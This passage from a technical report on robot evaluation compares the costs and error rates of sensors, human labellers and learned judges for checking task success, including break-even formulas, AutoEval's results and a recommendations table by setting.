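Wages for labelling differ widely between countries. The calculations below assume that an hour of a person's time costs $30 and that each attempt takes half a minute to label. An hour then covers 120 attempts, at 25 cents each. The table converts the hardware prices into the number of attempts a person could label for the same money:

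| Equipment | Price | Equivalent in labelled attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Load cells and amplifiers for two totes | $49 | 200 |
| Printed tags and a camera | About $50 | 200 |
| Home-built force sensor (Delta6) | $583 | 2,300 |
| Six of the cheapest motion-capture cameras | $3,954 | 15,800 |
| Robotiq wrist force sensor | $10,189 | 40,800 |
| Six mid-range motion-capture cameras | $14,994 | 60,000 |

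### When an instrument pays for itself

Suppose that an instrument costs *S* to set up and *c* per attempt to run, and that a person costs *h* per attempt. For *n* attempts, the instrument costs *S* + *nc* and the person costs *nh*. The instrument is cheaper when

*n* > *S* / (*h* − *c*),

that is, when the number of attempts exceeds the setup cost divided by the saving per attempt. If setup takes six hours and the instrument saves half a minute each time, the break-even point is 360 / 0.5 = 720 attempts.

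Buying hardware raises the break-even point by the number in the table's last column. The new break-even point is about 920 attempts with two scales and about 41,500 with the Robotiq sensor. If the same Robotiq sensor is used for 20 tasks, each with its own six hours of setup, the break-even point is about 2,800 attempts per task. A laboratory that already owns a force sensor for controlling the arm can leave out the sensor's price.

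The number of attempts needed to recover the setup time depends heavily on how long a person takes to check each one. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) reports that a person can go through the results of 50 attempts in one to two minutes, or about two seconds each. At that speed, six hours of setup would save time only after 10,800 attempts. If an inspector instead needs three minutes to photograph a plug, measure the gap and pull on it, the number falls to 120. Instruments therefore save time soonest on tasks that people check slowly, and many of these are contact tasks on which learned judges are also weak.

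Upkeep reduces the time saved. At 500 attempts a day, a ten-minute daily test adds 1.2 seconds to each attempt, which raises the break-even point only from 720 attempts to 750. At 20 attempts a day, the test adds 30 seconds to each attempt, which cancels the saving.

The number of attempts per task matters more than the total. Here are the human hours for 5,000 attempts, divided in two ways:

| Check | One task, 5,000 attempts | 100 tasks, 50 attempts each |
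|---|---|---|
| A person labels everything | 42 hours | 42 hours |
| A new instrument for each task | 6 hours | 600 hours |
| One shared instrument, and ten minutes to write each further rule | 6 hours | 22.5 hours |

With 50 attempts per task, an instrument has to take less than 25 minutes to set up. That is realistic only if the sensors are already in place and the new task just needs a new rule. Two scales can check every task that moves objects of known mass between the same totes, but a circuit inside one socket can't check a task that uses a different connector. An engineer with many short tasks should therefore put sensors in the fixtures that the tasks share.

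### What a wrong verdict costs

Compared with a learned judge, which is also cheap to run, an instrument saves almost no labour. The saving comes from fewer mistakes. Let *s* be the share of attempts that succeed. The expected saving per attempt is

If a robot succeeds on a fraction *s* of its attempts, switching from one check to another reduces the expected cost of errors per attempt by (1 − *s*) × (gain in specificity) × (cost of a false pass) + *s* × (gain in sensitivity) × (cost of a false fail).

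*Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026), which proposes judging attempts by a policy's own internal signals, sets targets of at most 2% false passes among failures and at least 90% sensitivity. Suppose a pair of tote scales just meets both targets, and the alternative is the judge from the battery example, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. Their sensitivity is the same, but the scales pass 2% of failed attempts and the judge passes 30%. If half of all attempts fail and each false pass costs $5, because somebody has to send out the missing batteries, the scales save 0.5 × 0.28 × $5 = $0.70 per attempt. Setup costs about $230, including six hours of work, so the scales pay for themselves after about 330 attempts.

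For a robot that succeeds 99% of the time, the saving falls to 1.4 cents per attempt and the break-even point rises to about 16,400 attempts. A station that handles a package every three seconds gets there in less than two eight-hour shifts, but a laboratory robot might take a month.

A false fail usually leads to a retry. In Telrandhe and Sharma's first session, a successful attempt took 18 to 40 seconds and a failed one up to 48. During training, a false pass can waste much more time. Each training run in the drawer experiment used 5,040 simulated attempts, which would take about six days on a real arm that made 850 attempts a day. The engineer could lose most of that time if the judge had been rewarding the wrong drawer. Setting up an encoder takes little time by comparison, even if the engineer never uses the robot for that task again.

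### AutoEval: automation without instruments

AutoEval is the most fully documented effort to automate checking without sensors on the objects. It tests policies that have already been trained. A low-cost arm runs the policy, a learned classifier decides whether the attempt succeeded, and a second policy resets the scene for the next attempt. Zhou and colleagues built three stations for five tasks: opening a drawer, closing it, moving a toy eggplant into a sink, moving it into a basket, and folding a cloth.

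Setting up a task takes these steps:

1. Drive the arm by hand and save about 1,000 images of successes and failures, which takes less than ten minutes.
2. Label the images and train a small vision-language model to answer one question about them, such as "Is the drawer open?"
3. Test the model on about 100 other images and on new footage. Add the images that it gets wrong to its training data until it is over 95% accurate.
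4. Record 50 to 100 demonstrations of resetting the scene, which usually takes less than two hours, and train the reset policy on them.
5. Set limits on the arm's reach and force, and arrange for the system to message a person when it gets stuck.

This takes one to three hours of human effort, and less than five hours in total including training. Zhou and colleagues give a general figure of 500 attempts a day, but a station completed about 850 in one 24-hour test on the drawer. A person had to intervene three times, for about a minute each time. The researchers estimate running the same number of attempts by hand would have taken about 16 hours.

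To test the results, Zhou and colleagues compared AutoEval's success counts for six policies with counts from tests run by people. The average correlation was 0.942, where 1 would be perfect. AutoEval also ranked the policies almost correctly, and when it put two in the wrong order, their success rates were close. But a high correlation was easier to achieve because the policies ranged from complete failure to almost complete success. The totals for all six policies, out of 300 attempts per task, show where the methods disagreed:

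| Task | Successes counted by AutoEval | Successes counted by people |
|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 104 | 98 |
| Close the drawer | 165 | 153 |
| Eggplant into the basket | 46 | 46 |
| Eggplant into the sink | 47 | 47 |
| Fold the cloth | 46 | 35 |

The largest gap was in folding, where AutoEval recorded 12 successes out of 50 for a policy called Open π0 and people counted 3. Some of the differences could be due to chance, but AutoEval's count was higher in 10 of the 12 cases where the counts differed.

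Navasardyan and colleagues point out that this comparison tests the whole system, not just the classifier. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 attempts on the sink task and found three false passes, all linked to failed resets. An eggplant left in the sink from the previous attempt looks like a success. A rule that requires the right starting state, like the zero reading on a tote scale, would have caught these cases. The classifiers were still 96% accurate after about 200 hours of use over two months. The motors overheated after about eight hours, so the stations now rest for 20 minutes every six hours.

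Zhou and colleagues avoided instruments because earlier automated systems each worked only for the task they were built for. Those systems relied on hand-written success rules, or on springs and magnets that reset the scene. The researchers wanted one method that would work for both cloth and drawers, and would keep working when the scene changed slightly.

That argument is convincing for the cloth, which has no obvious place for a sensor, but weaker for the drawer. AutoEval also takes work to set up, since every task requires new images and demonstrations. Most of the recording time goes into the reset policy, which an instrumented station would also need. People counted the drawer as open at 1.5 cm, which a single encoder could measure. For their public drawer station, Zhou and colleagues replaced the learned reset policy with scripted movements. For a drawer, it would be sensible to combine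 AutoEval's automatic resets with an encoder as the check.

Newer systems aim to reduce the work per task. *From Rollout to Reset* (2026) argues that AutoEval could train a reset policy and a classifier for each task only because AutoEval's tasks have a single step, and instead plans each reset from the scene as the policy left it. *ScaleEvals* (2026) drops resets and lets the robot keep playing with the objects, which acrylic barriers keep within its reach.

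### Which check for which job

These costs, together with the accuracy of each method, lead to the following recommendations:

| Setting | Task | Recommended check | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory cell | Inserting a plug or part | A circuit or switch in the fixture, plus depth and a force limit | The same fixture serves thousands of attempts, and judges are weak on contact |
| Factory cell | Loading parts into a tray | A switch or load cell under each place | Each part has one correct place, so the rule rarely changes |
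| Warehouse picking | Moving items of known weight | A scale under each tote | One pair of scales serves many products |
| Warehouse picking | Choosing between items of similar weight | Scales, plus a barcode or radio tag | Weight shows that something moved but not which product |
| Laboratory bench | Pouring or scooping | Scales under the containers | The amount is the goal, and scales are cheap |
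| Laboratory bench | Opening drawers or doors | An encoder on each one the robot could confuse | It detects wrong-object failures during training |
| Laboratory bench | Many tasks with about 50 attempts each | A person who labels final images | Setup would take longer than labelling |
| Laboratory bench | Folding cloth, over many attempts | A classifier trained for that task, plus an audit sample | No simple sensor measures a fold |
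| Home | Closing doors and appliances | A magnetic switch | It is cheap, and the door stays in the same place for years |
| Home | Putting objects away | A learned judge that can answer "cannot tell", plus the user's corrections | The objects change too often for sensors |
| Home | Tidying or cleaning | The person who asked | People disagree about what counts as done |

Every row also needs an audit sample, except those where a person already judges everything. The evidence is strongest for the laboratory rows. Arkhangelskiy's benchmark imitates warehouse picking, but on a laboratory bench with four kinds of object. The home rows are the least certain because FailBench's recordings all come from tabletop arms with two-fingered grippers, not humanoids or robots that move around a room. Zhou and colleagues expect success to be harder to judge for mobile robots, whose cameras may see only part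 of the scene.

### Measuring a few tasks and trusting the judge on the rest

A tempting way to save money is to put sensors on four of 20 tasks, confirm that the learned judge agrees with them, and then rely on the judge for the other 16. This works only if the measured and unmeasured tasks are alike in several ways:

- **Evidence:** the difference between a success and a near miss must be about equally visible. A judge that recognises a battery in the wrong tote may still miss a loose plug.
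- **View:** the cameras, lighting and hidden areas must be similar.
- **Failures:** the policy must fail in similar ways. A drawer task with one drawer shows nothing about whether the judge can tell three drawers apart.
- **Training:** if the judge provides the reward on the unmeasured tasks, it must also do so on the measured ones. Otherwise, only the unmeasured tasks put the judge under Goodhart pressure.

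FailBench gives an idea of how much a judge's accuracy can vary when these conditions do not hold. Gemini 3 Flash's balanced accuracy on the 13 collections with both successes and failures had a standard deviation of about 0.10. Suppose that an engineer's tasks vary as much as those collections, and that the judge averages 0.80 on *k* measured tasks. The 95% range for one unmeasured task is then about

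0.80 ± 1.96 × 0.10 × √(1 + 1/*k*).

With four measured tasks, the margin is 0.22, so the judge's accuracy on the next task could be anywhere from 0.58 (little better than guessing) to nearly perfect. Measuring 20 tasks reduces the margin only to 0.20. More measurements improve the estimate of the judge's average accuracy but do little to predict its accuracy on any particular task.

Tasks in one laboratory probably vary less than this because they share a robot and cameras, but they can still differ. With the same type of arm and the same method, AutoEval's counts matched the human counts exactly on both eggplant tasks but were almost a third too high on cloth folding.

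A few measured tasks are more useful for choosing between judges. Navasardyan and colleagues ranked 13 models by their average scores on real recordings and again on simulated ones, and the two rankings were almost the same (correlation 0.95). But a single task is a poor basis for the choice, because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4 each clearly beat the other on some collections.

Engineers can also use measured tasks to rule out a learned judge. If the judge fails on a task where the result is easy to see, they have good reason to distrust it on harder ones. Judging an easy task correctly is only weak evidence that it can judge the others, so the sensors should go on the hardest task in each group of similar tasks.

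The remaining 16 tasks still need some direct evidence, which inspectors can gather by checking a random sample of the judge's passes. By the earlier sampling formula, a sample of 29 passes per task is very likely to include a false one if at least 10% of the judge's passes are false. Checking 29 passes for each of the 16 tasks takes 464 inspections, or about four hours at half a minute each, while setting up an instrument for every task would take 96 hours. The engineer can then add instruments only for tasks where inspectors find false passes or can't settle the result in half a minute.
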